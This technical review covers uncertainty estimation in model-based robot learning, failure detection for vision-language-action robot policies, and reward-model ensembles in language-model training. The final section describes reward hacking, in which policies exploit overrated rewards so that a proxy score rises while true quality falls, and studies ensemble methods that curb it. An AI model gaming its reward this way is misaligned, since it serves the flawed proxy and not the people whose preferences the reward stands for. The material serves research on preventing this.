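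MOPO's penalty is also gradual, whereas MOReL, from the same year, ends an imagined run when uncertainty passes a threshold. Under MOPO, the policy can cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar states if the reward outweighs the penalty.

### Five heads on one recurrent trunk

RWM-U's dynamics model predicts the robot's state 0.02 seconds ahead. The state is 45 numbers describing the body's velocity and tilt and each joint's position, speed and torque. The model has a recurrent trunk, a network that carries a summary of past states and motor commands from step to step. Five small heads take this summary as input, and each predicts a mean and a noise level for the next state.

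During training, the model reads 32 recorded steps and then predicts eight more, using its own predictions as inputs, so it learns to handle its own small errors. The training data contain about 6 million transitions, or 33 hours of robot time, and training takes about an hour on one graphics card.

The policy then trains in the learned simulator. In each of 2,500 rounds, 4,096 imagined robots take 100 steps each, which is two seconds of walking per robot and about 237 days in total. The reward is highest when the robot moves at the commanded speed, and it is reduced for faults such as unwanted contacts and jerky movements. At every step, the algorithm also subtracts $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the five heads' mean predictions. SPiDR's penalty for disagreement has the same form, but its ensemble consists of physics simulators with different settings.

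The developers call the combination MOPO-PPO because it applies MOPO's penalty but trains the policy with PPO instead of MOPO's SAC. They consider algorithms like SAC, which depend heavily on a learned critic, less reliable for legged robots.

### Too little penalty and too much

The weight $\lambda$ determines whether the policy walks at all. Suppose the policy can choose among three behaviours with the imagined rewards and disagreements below (the numbers are invented).

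| Behaviour | Imagined reward | Disagreement | Net, λ = 0.5 | Net, λ = 1 | Net, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested gait | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Practised gait | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Standing still | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

With a weight of 0.5, the policy picks the untested gait, which looks best only because the model's predictions about it are wrong. With a weight of 1, it picks the practised gait, and with a weight of 2, it stands still.

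Li, Krause and Hutter saw the same progression when they trained policies with different weights for ANYmal D and the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but collided with things or failed to walk when tested. At 2.0 or above, the robots stood in place or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1.0 produced steady walking. On the physical robots, a weight of 0.2 led to unstable gaits and frequent collisions, 2.0 left them almost motionless, and 1.0 worked.

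Imagined reward therefore can't be used to choose the weight, because the policies that exploited the model's errors had high imagined rewards. Choosing it requires testing the finished policies on a robot or in a trusted simulator. Choosing the number of critics in SAC-N raised the same problem.

### Baselines and the hardware test

The developers compared MOPO-PPO with three related methods that used the same network design. MBPO uses SAC without the penalty, MBPO-PPO uses PPO without the penalty, and MOPO uses SAC with the penalty. They also included CQL, which learns without a dynamics model. The three simulated tasks were reaching with a robot arm, walking with ANYmal D and walking with the G1. Each method learned from four kinds of recorded data, which came from an untrained policy, a partly trained policy, a fully trained policy, and a mixture of different stages of training.

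On the arm, CQL and the SAC-based methods were competitive, and good data coverage limited the harm from model errors. On the walking tasks, the policies trained without a penalty fell or collided, and the SAC-based methods were much weaker even with a penalty. MOPO-PPO had the best scores overall. The penalty alone does not explain the walking results, because MOPO also used it. Mixed data produced the highest rewards, about the same as expert data.

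For the hardware test, the developers trained ANYmal D policies on a million transitions with different shares of simulated and real data. The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

A policy trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned physics simulator scored 0.88. The best offline policy scored 0.03 higher, but its margin of error was also 0.03, so the two are best treated as equal. This is a strong result for a policy that never interacted with the robot or a physics simulator during training. However, four fifths of the data behind the best policy came from a physics simulator, so the method has not removed the need for one.

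Adding more real data eventually made the policy worse because of how the developers collected it. The robot walked inside a virtual boundary under a competent policy, so the data contained few falls or near-falls. A model trained mostly on such data learns little about what happens when the robot loses its balance. The simulated data covered more of those cases.

### Errors over a hundred imagined steps

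These experiments show that the penalty helps a policy, but they don't measure how closely disagreement matches the model's error. Singh, an independent researcher, measured this in a later audit. Singh rebuilt the dynamics model from the published descriptions and confirmed before training that its losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The audit covered the released model and new ones trained on the released data, ten 20-second episodes of ANYmal D walking. The episodes provide 20 non-overlapping test runs of 400 steps.

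A model that uses its own predictions as inputs can drift far from reality. Singh compared training on such predictions, as RWM-U does, with training only on recorded inputs. On ten episodes left out of training, using only recorded inputs led to 5.9 times as much error after 368 steps and was worse on every episode. On one pair of these episodes, it did worse than always predicting the average state. But it was slightly more accurate over a single step on short test stretches, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to long-run accuracy.

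The released model is the ensemble mentioned earlier whose disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its errors over 100 steps. One step ahead, the correlation was 0.83. The 100-step figure could be misleading because errors grow during a run, so a simple step counter would also correlate with them. Singh therefore compared disagreement with a step counter, and disagreement ranked errors better over every horizon from eight steps up.

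The size of the movement the model predicts at each step is a stronger baseline for predicting error, and it also requires no ensemble. On 70 test stretches of up to 100 steps, the linear correlation with error was 0.28 higher for disagreement than for predicted movement. Over 368 steps, the linear comparison was inconclusive, but disagreement had the higher rank correlation with error.

The disagreement was far too small even one step ahead, where one-standard-deviation intervals contained only 16% of true values. At 100 steps, they contained 4.6%. To reach 68% coverage, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

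### Why the ensemble was overconfident

One cause is the shared trunk, which holds 89% of each member's parameters, so the heads can differ only in how they map the trunk's output to predictions. If the trunk discards the early signs of a slipping foot, all five heads fail to predict the slip.

To measure the effect of sharing a trunk, Singh trained five fully separate models. On the 20 held-out runs, they cut the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8 and raised coverage by 6 points. However, the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total and were trained on the data in different orders. When Singh matched the total size, the test was too small to confirm a gain. Sharing a trunk therefore probably accounts for less than a factor of two in the ratio of error to spread.

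Separate models were still overconfident when predicting one step ahead, before errors could build up. On four held-out runs, their mean squared error was 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for Singh's shared-trunk ensembles. Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from errors that the models share.

The second cause is how the released code feeds predictions back into the model. At each step it averages the five heads' predictions and gives every head that average as its next input. Suppose one head predicts that the robot moves 1.0 centimetre per step and another predicts 1.2. If each continued from its own prediction, they would be 20 centimetres apart after 100 steps. Because both continue from the average position, their predictions differ by only 0.2 centimetres at every step. If the true movement is 1.0 centimetre per step, the averaged run is wrong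 by 10 centimetres after 100 steps, despite that small difference.

Singh fed each ensemble member its own predictions, much as PETS does when a particle keeps one member throughout. This raised the released model's coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33% and closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This flaw matters less for the penalty than those numbers suggest. Singh found it in the rollout that the code uses to evaluate the model, but did not test the mode used in policy training, where the code carries one ensemble member's prediction forward for each imagined robot. MOPO's argument also concerns only the error in each step, so a penalty need not grow with accumulated error. Singh's result does count against the developers' statement that uncertainty propagates effectively over long horizons.

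The third problem affects the noise level that each head predicts. In the released code, the model draws a random sample from its predicted distribution, and the loss is the squared distance between this sample and the true next state $y$. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and noise level $\sigma$, the expected loss is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=0$ whatever the real noise. PETS minimises a different loss, which for a single number is

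$$\frac{(\mu-y)^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2 .$$

If the squared error averages 0.04, this loss is lowest at $\sigma=0.2$, the correct value. The released loss would be 0.08 at that noise level and only 0.04 at a noise level of zero.

Singh tested this on artificial data with known noise. With the released loss, the predicted noise settled at 1/22 of the true level, while with the PETS-style loss it averaged 98%. In the released robot model, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Li, Krause and Hutter had interpreted the low values as a sign of little randomness in the environment, but the released loss pushes the predicted noise towards zero in any environment.

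The third problem doesn't shrink RWM-U's penalty, which uses only the spread of the means, but it would have ruined MOPO's original penalty, which consisted of predicted noise. The problem seems uncommon. Of the 13 public code repositories that Singh inspected, ten use the same kind of noise output, and one of those ten offers the faulty loss as an option.

### Partial repairs

Combining the first two changes, so that separately trained members also used their own predictions as inputs, helped further. Coverage at 100 steps was 48% for ensembles of three on 20 held-out runs and 60% for an ensemble of five, though on only four runs. Correcting the noise loss as well did not improve the result.

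Singh also tried leaving the model unchanged and multiplying its spread by a separate factor for each prediction horizon. With factors fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, the released model's one-standard-deviation coverage was within 10 percentage points of the expected 68% at every horizon. But at 100 steps, two-standard-deviation intervals contained only 84% of true values instead of the expected 95%. The model makes large errors more often than a normal distribution implies, and rescaling the spread can't correct that.

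This repair was less reliable on episodes that a model had never seen. For Singh's own models, pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right. But when Singh checked each model on individual held-out runs at different horizons, only 72 of 180 results fell inside the target band. The errors averaged out in the pooled figure because intervals were too wide on some runs and too narrow on others.

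All of these measurements come from one robot walking on flat ground with one gait, and from a small fraction of the data that RWM-U normally uses. There is no record of the released model's training data, so the model may have trained on the episodes used to test it. RWM-U's first author told Singh that the released code is several revisions removed from the code that trained the model, so the exact factors may not apply to the robots in the hardware test.

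Singh also trained no policy, so the audit cannot show whether better-scaled disagreement would make a robot walk better. An intermediate test, comparing the penalty with the model's error in predicted reward, was impossible because the released data omit the speed commands that the reward depends on.

### Ranking, scale and the penalty weight

MOPO's guarantee requires an uncertainty estimate at least as large as the model's error. RWM-U's spread is too small even one step ahead, so the guarantee does not cover it. But the developers chose the weight by testing policies, which can correct any constant scaling error. If the spread is 6.6 times too small everywhere, a weight of 1.0 has the same effect as a weight of 0.15 on a correctly sized spread.

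The relative sizes of the disagreements also matter, as well as their order, because the penalty has to outweigh the false reward that the model's errors create. If the untested gait in the earlier table had a disagreement of 0.40 instead of 0.90, the order of the three behaviours would be the same, but no weight would make the policy choose the practised gait. It would prefer the untested gait at any weight up to about 2.6 and standing still at any higher weight.

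The factor by which RWM-U's spread must be multiplied to match its error also grows during an imagined run, from 6.6 to 31 over 100 steps. No single penalty weight can correct for both. Singh warns that part of this growth reflects accumulated error, which a one-step penalty is not meant to cover. No one has measured how much the one-step error outgrows the spread late in a run.

Policies failed at weights of 0.5 and 2.0, so the usable weights span less than a factor of four, which also limits how wrong the scale of the spread can be. If a redesign such as separate trunks doubled the spread, a weight of 1.0 would act like the old 2.0, at which the robots barely moved. The developers would then have to find a new weight by testing more policies, some of which would make the robot fall. If the spread were calibrated, a weight that worked for one model would be more likely to work for the next.

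## Detecting what a general-purpose robot policy has not learned

Many robot arms learn by *imitation*, copying the motions in recorded demonstrations. They have no reward, so their developers can't subtract disagreement from it as the quadruped's designers could. An uncertainty estimate can still make such a robot stop and ask for help, and it can help developers choose which demonstrations to record next.

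### Robots that ask for help

A robot that drifts slightly off a demonstrated path reaches states that no demonstration covers, and its errors compound. A method called DAgger counters this by letting the half-trained learner act and adding the states it reaches to the training data. This puts an unfinished policy in control of a machine. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used an ensemble to decide when the learner may act. An expert supplies an action $a$ at every step. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) states the rule, the situation counts as safe for the learner only if

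$$|a-\bar a(s)|\le\bar\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma(s)\le\bar\sigma,$$

where $\bar a(s)$ is the average of the members' actions and $\sigma(s)$ is their spread.

If the expert steers by 0.30 and the members average 0.32 with a spread of 0.4, the match is probably luck, and the expert keeps control. If the members all steer by 0.90, the spread is tiny but the first condition fails. That condition catches errors that every member shares, but works only while an expert supplies actions.

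A deployed robot has to decide for itself when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that get their next step from a language model. Suppose a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model writes four candidate steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option $y$ a probability $f(y)$.

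KnowNo turns these probabilities into a decision with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. The developers collect $N$ scenarios with known correct answers and compute the score $1-f(y)$ for the correct option in each. To allow a failure rate of $\epsilon$, they set the threshold $\hat q$ to the $\lceil(N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$-th smallest score. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with $f(y)\ge1-\hat q$. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

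With 400 scenarios and $\epsilon=0.15$, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. When the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks a question. When the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

The new scenario's score is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ scores, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The set therefore contains the correct option at least that often, however inaccurate the model's probabilities are. A worse model only leads to larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the robot still met its target, but the share of trials requiring help rose from 67% to 86%.

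This basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold so that, with 99% probability, the method would meet the target on later scenarios using the calibration set they had drawn. To handle plans with several steps, they scored each plan by the lowest probability among its correct steps.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios and that the person always answers correctly. The text given to the model must also describe every relevant object, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. That last assumption did not always hold in an office kitchen. With a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. It completed the task without help in 51% of trials. Meeting a target can also require frequent help. In a food-sorting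 task with a target of 75%, the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

### From an instruction to a motion

KnowNo leaves the motion to a separate controller. A *vision-language-action policy*, or VLA, is a single network that takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state and outputs motor commands. SmolVLA, a small VLA, outputs 50 commands at a time, each made up of seven numbers, so there is no short list of options to assign probabilities to.

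Many of these policies produce motions by *flow matching*. During training, the algorithm draws a demonstrated motion $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$ and mixes them:

$$x_s=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,x_1,\qquad 0\le s\le1.$$

The network takes the mixture, the time $s$ and the robot's observation as input, and learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$. These predictions form a *velocity field*. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the field in small steps. If the motion were a single number and every demonstration had the value 1, the velocity from a starting point of 0.2 would be 0.8, and ten steps of 0.1 in $s$ would end at 1.

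Different noise samples can produce different motions, which is useful when a task has several good solutions. Suppose half the demonstrators pick up a cup by the handle and half by the rim. A policy that has learned the task perfectly will use both grasps, so its samples will spread widely, and this spread is aleatoric uncertainty. A policy that has never seen a cup might produce nearly the same wrong motion from every noise sample.

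Römer and colleagues compared uncertainty with failure rates across ten long simulated tasks for three VLA-type policies. A measure of the spread of a single policy's samples had rank correlations of 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29 with failure. Disagreement between two policies, measured by the method described below, had correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44.

The spread among samples does give a robot several motions to choose from. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) trained a model to predict how far each sampled motion deviates from an expert's, and the robot executes the one with the lowest predicted deviation. A separate monitor checks for unusual internal states. Conformal calibration turns each prediction into an upper bound on the deviation, but the guarantee covers a single sampled motion under calibration conditions and does not automatically extend to a motion chosen for its low predicted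 deviation.

### Disagreement between velocity fields

In an ensemble, the epistemic part of the entropy formula equals the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between each member's distribution and the ensemble's average. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The average divergence over all pairs of members is an upper bound on the epistemic part, so Römer and colleagues looked for an efficient way to compute the divergence between two flow policies.

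Let $p^1_s$ and $p^2_s$ be the distributions of half-formed motions at time $s$, and $u^1_s$ and $u^2_s$ the velocity fields that move them. At $s=0$ both policies start from the same noise, so the divergence is zero. The final divergence is whatever accumulates from there. Because a flow moves probability around without creating or destroying any, the rate of growth is

$$\frac{d}{ds}D(p^1_s\,\|\,p^2_s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^1_s}\Big[(u^1_s-u^2_s)\cdot(\nabla\log p^1_s-\nabla\log p^2_s)\Big].$$

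The gradients of the log densities look hard to obtain. But the noise is Gaussian, and a classical result called Tweedie's formula then gives them in terms of the velocity:

$$\nabla\log p_s(x)=\frac{s\,u_s(x)-x}{1-s}.$$

When one gradient is subtracted from the other, $x$ cancels and leaves $\frac{s}{1-s}(u^1_s-u^2_s)$. Substituting this and adding up the growth from 0 to 1 gives

$$D(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^1_s}\big\lVert u^1_s(x)-u^2_s(x)\big\rVert^2\,ds.$$

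For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1, the integral is 0.5 nats, which matches the known divergence between them.

The resulting score is *velocity-field disagreement*, or VFD. The computer follows one policy from noise to motion, evaluates the other policy's velocity at the same points, and sums the weighted squared differences. It then swaps the two policies, repeats the calculation, and averages the two results. With ten steps, the weight rises from 0 at the first step, when the motion is pure noise, to 1 halfway and 9 at the last step. Two policies that have both learned the handle grasp and the rim grasp predict similar velocities at every point, so the score stays low. Comparing their finished motions instead would often pair a handle grasp with a rim grasp and count the difference as disagreement.

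The identity holds for exact velocity fields, which trained networks only approximate. Training several large policies from scratch would take too much computation, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. Errors from pretraining can appear in both copies, much as errors in a shared trunk affect every head.

### Catching failures and choosing demonstrations

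For failure detection, Römer and colleagues computed the score every time the policy generated a motion and raised an alarm when it exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold using conformal prediction on 10 to 20 successful runs per task. Such thresholds limit false alarms in normal successful runs, but they do not guarantee how many failures the robot will catch.

The tests covered a simulated pushing task, simulated household tasks with seven kinds of change (such as new camera angles and object layouts), and a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects on its table. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 72%, 8 percentage points above the best earlier method, with 79% on the household tasks and 73% on the real arm. Using four policies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real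 arm to 78% but increased the time added to each decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

A procedure called SAVE uses the same score to choose which demonstrations to collect. It computes VFD on the first camera images of many possible starting scenes and averages the scores for each task $k$ to get $U_k$. It then draws tasks with probability proportional to $U_k^{\tau}$, and an expert demonstrates the most uncertain scene in each drawn task. With $\tau=2.5$, a task with twice the uncertainty of another is drawn 5.7 times as often. Drawing at random keeps a whole batch of requests from going to one task. The policies then train on an even mixture of old and new data.

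The real arm had to put a bowl on a plate, stack bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with partial credit for each stage. After 150 demonstrations, SAVE with VFD reached an average success of 47%, compared with 39% for the best of three alternatives: random choice, visual variety and a different uncertainty score. In simulation with SmolVLA, choosing tasks by uncertainty instead of evenly added 11.1 percentage points, while choosing the starting scene by uncertainty added 3.4.

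### Measuring distance from the demonstrations

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, questioned in October 2026 whether the second policy was necessary. If two policies disagree where demonstrations are scarce, a single policy might reveal the same gap through its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent an observation inside the network. They measured how far a new embedding $z$ lies from the embeddings $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_N)$ of the training demonstrations. Similarity falls with distance,

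$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

and the uncertainty is the *kernel variance*

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z),$$

where $K$ holds the similarities among the demonstrations, $\ell$ sets the length scale and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. The inverse matrix keeps near-duplicate demonstrations from counting as independent evidence.

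With a single demonstration, the formula reduces to $u=1-k^2/(1+\lambda)$. For $\ell=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the variance is 0.01 at the demonstration, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The formula doesn't include actions or outcomes and requires no training.

Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA, using the simulated tasks and the SAVE procedure from the earlier study. One version reads the policy's combined representation of images, instruction and robot state, and the other reads the part of the network that generates the motion. The table gives averages over three training runs.

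| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task failure | Final success with SAVE | Minutes to score 500 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 61.9% | 38.8 |
| Kernel variance, combined input | 1 | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.8 |
| Kernel variance, motion generator | 1 | 0.75 | 61.8% | 8.9 |
| Count of demonstrations per task | – | 0.82 | – | – |

Choosing demonstrations at random led to 54.7% success. The faster kernel score took about a fiftieth of VFD's time, adding about 15 minutes of computing to a full run of SAVE, compared with about 15 hours for VFD. Three runs are too few to rank the methods by final success, and VFD did worse here than the 67.1% in the original study. The setup also favored the kernel score, because SAVE could request a demonstration that the policy already had. The kernel score's variance drops to its minimum at a scene as soon as that scene's demonstration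 joins the data, so all 75 requests brought new demonstrations, compared with about 69 with VFD.

### What the standard test rewards

The last row of the table ranks tasks by how many demonstrations the policy has trained on. This ranking is not an uncertainty estimate, but it predicts failure at least as well as every learned score. Before SAVE begins, the policy has trained on demonstrations of three of the ten tasks. It succeeds in 70–88% of runs on those three and almost never on the other seven, so any score that separates the two groups predicts failure well.

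Ranking scenes within a task is a different problem, and the standard scenes hardly test it. At the start, differences between tasks accounted for 71–76% of the variation in outcomes, and repeatable differences between scenes of the same task for only 3–7%. After ten rounds of random demonstrations, 44% of the variation came from chance differences between repeated runs of the same scene. Keller and colleagues measured within-task ranking by AUROC, the probability that a failure gets a higher score than a success. Guessing gives 0.5, the motion-generator score reached 0.61, and VFD reached 0.55.

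This finding fits SAVE's results, where most of the gain came from choosing tasks. Detecting a missing task is still useful, because a deployed robot has no demonstration count for a task nobody anticipated. The criticism applies less directly to VFD's failure-detection results, which used scores taken during runs under changed conditions.

### Small changes to one policy's weights

Another way to avoid a second policy is to disturb the weights of the first. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a random matrix to selected weight matrices,

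$$\Delta W=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A B^{\top},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input size and $\sigma$ sets the strength. They compare the motions of the original policy and four disturbed copies. All five start from the same noise, so a choice between handle and rim contributes little to the variance, and each copy keeps its disturbance for a whole run.

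On 6,000 simulated runs with altered positions, surroundings or objects, weight disturbance had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the variance of one policy's samples, and it scored higher in all 12 test suites. An entropy-based measure of sample spread averaged 0.843 and scored higher than weight disturbance in six of the 12. So the spread of one policy's samples can predict failure without measuring epistemic uncertainty. A likely reason is that samples spread more widely on tasks the policy had no demonstrations for, as Keller and colleagues found with SmolVLA.

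The strength $\sigma$ needs tuning. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm, where 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the real-world value using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so the method needs some failed runs for tuning even though it requires no training.

A more principled approach draws the weights from an approximate posterior. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) found that BayesDiff, an earlier method of this kind, is flawed because it in effect draws new weights at every step of the flow. Suppose uncertainty about the weights shifts the velocity with a variance of 1. If the shift stays the same over $T$ steps of length $1/T$, the finished motion also has a variance of 1. If each step has an independent shift, the shifts partly cancel and the variance is only $1/T$, or 0.01 for 100 steps.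 Bootstrapped DQN follows one head for a whole episode for a similar reason.

On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6–23% of the spread that thousands of separate weight draws produced, while the corrected method came within 0.2% of that spread. In failure detection, the better version of the corrected method outperformed the other single-policy methods on one benchmark and matched the best of them on another, where ensembles of two separately trained policies did better. It took 1.85 seconds per decision on a large VLA, which is too slow for real-time control.

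### Brief peaks and long averages

A monitor also has to combine scores from hundreds of steps into one decision. Suppose one run has an uncertainty of 1, except for 30 consecutive steps at 3 while the robot fumbles, and another stays at 1.3 throughout. Over 300 steps the averages are 1.2 and 1.3, so the fumbled run looks safer. Using the highest average over any 50 consecutive steps instead gives 2.2 for the fumbled run and 1.3 for the other.

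*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in OpenVLA, a policy whose entropy is easy to compute because it chooses each command from 256 values. On long tasks, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Using the highest average over a 70-step window raised the AUROC to 0.699, and giving more weight to jerky commands and to the most informative directions of movement raised it to 0.838.

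Scoring a run by its single highest step worked worse than using the plain average, because successful runs also contain brief harmless spikes. The useful signal lasted a few seconds. The figure of 0.838 also depended on settings tuned on other runs of the same tasks, and it was 0.715 with settings from a different set of tasks. Run length may also contribute, because a failed run often lasts until time runs out and so has more windows that could produce a high maximum.

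### Unfamiliar scenes that do no harm

A policy can succeed in many situations it has never seen. An unfamiliar piece of fruit in the background, for example, may not change the robot's motion. In tests by Römer and colleagues, two detectors of unfamiliar images correctly raised no alarm in only 58% and 54% of successful runs, compared with 81% for VFD. In Lee and Har's tests, one novelty detector had an AUROC of 0.968 on one simulated suite and 0.542 on another. The same detector was the best method on their real arm, which was trained on one task with a green cup and tested with a black one. It scored 0.948 there, compared with 0.862 for weight disturbance. They suggest that novelty is more closely associated with failure when the robot has only one task in a fairly constrained setting.

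Kernel variance is designed to measure how unfamiliar an input is, so Keller and colleagues tested how it relates to lost task success. They trained new policies on all ten tasks and then changed the inputs. Changes that reduced success more were generally easier to detect, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 across the kernel scores and VFD, but there were large exceptions. Among changes that the motion-generator score detected almost perfectly, the drop in success ranged from less than 20 points to a complete loss. Some scene changes lowered success by about 40 points, though that score detected them only moderately well. Low variance also does not prove that a policy can do the task, because a policy can fail to learn from a demonstration it has seen.

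Asking for help is worthwhile only if the helper does better than the robot's own policy. Keller and colleagues used a second policy, trained on altered inputs, as a stand-in for a human supervisor. With heavily reworded instructions, the second policy succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 13% for the original. When something partly hid the target object, its success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's. Moving the camera reduced both policies' success rates by about the same amount.

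## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

Most language models go through a stage of training in which the reward comes from a second learned model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. This training tends to favor answers that the reward model overrates, just as offline training favors actions that a critic overrates. Since 2022, several groups have tried to prevent this with ensembles of reward models.

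### A reward learned from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model $r$ to them. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

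The comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. For example, scores of 2 and 1 predict that 73% of people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

The language model is the policy $\pi$, and it trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. PPO is the standard algorithm for this. A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score.

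Both methods push towards answers unlike those in the comparison data, and the reward model is least reliable on such answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy model learns from them, and the policy trains against the proxy. The gold score rises at first, but with enough optimisation it falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. This is called *overoptimisation*, and it is a measurable form of *reward hacking*.

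With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its data set. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and is back at its starting level by 55 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law that also accounts for the number of comparisons. It explained 97–99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

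### Members that differ only in their last layer

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new random final layer and its own resample of human comparisons between summaries, then trained the whole network. To test the ensemble, they used it to select 4,096 training comparisons, each the most informative of 16 candidates by the ensemble's estimate. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

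Poor uncertainty estimates were probably the cause. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on labels from another reward model, so they knew the right probabilities and could measure each error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Resampling made no significant difference. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, so the total uncertainty was about right even though the epistemic part was poorly estimated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they were copied from one pretrained model.

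Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had much better results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with members that differed even less. Their five reward models shared the same pretrained base and data and differed only in random seed. They compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of an answer: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people.

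In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance led to no overoptimisation, but using the mean led to some when labels were noisy. Under PPO, these first two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

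The members' disagreement during training suggests why caution helped. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the members' mean reward, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers that some members overrated, and their disagreement reflected those errors even though it had ranked errors poorly in Gleave and Irving's tests.

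### Members with separate pretraining

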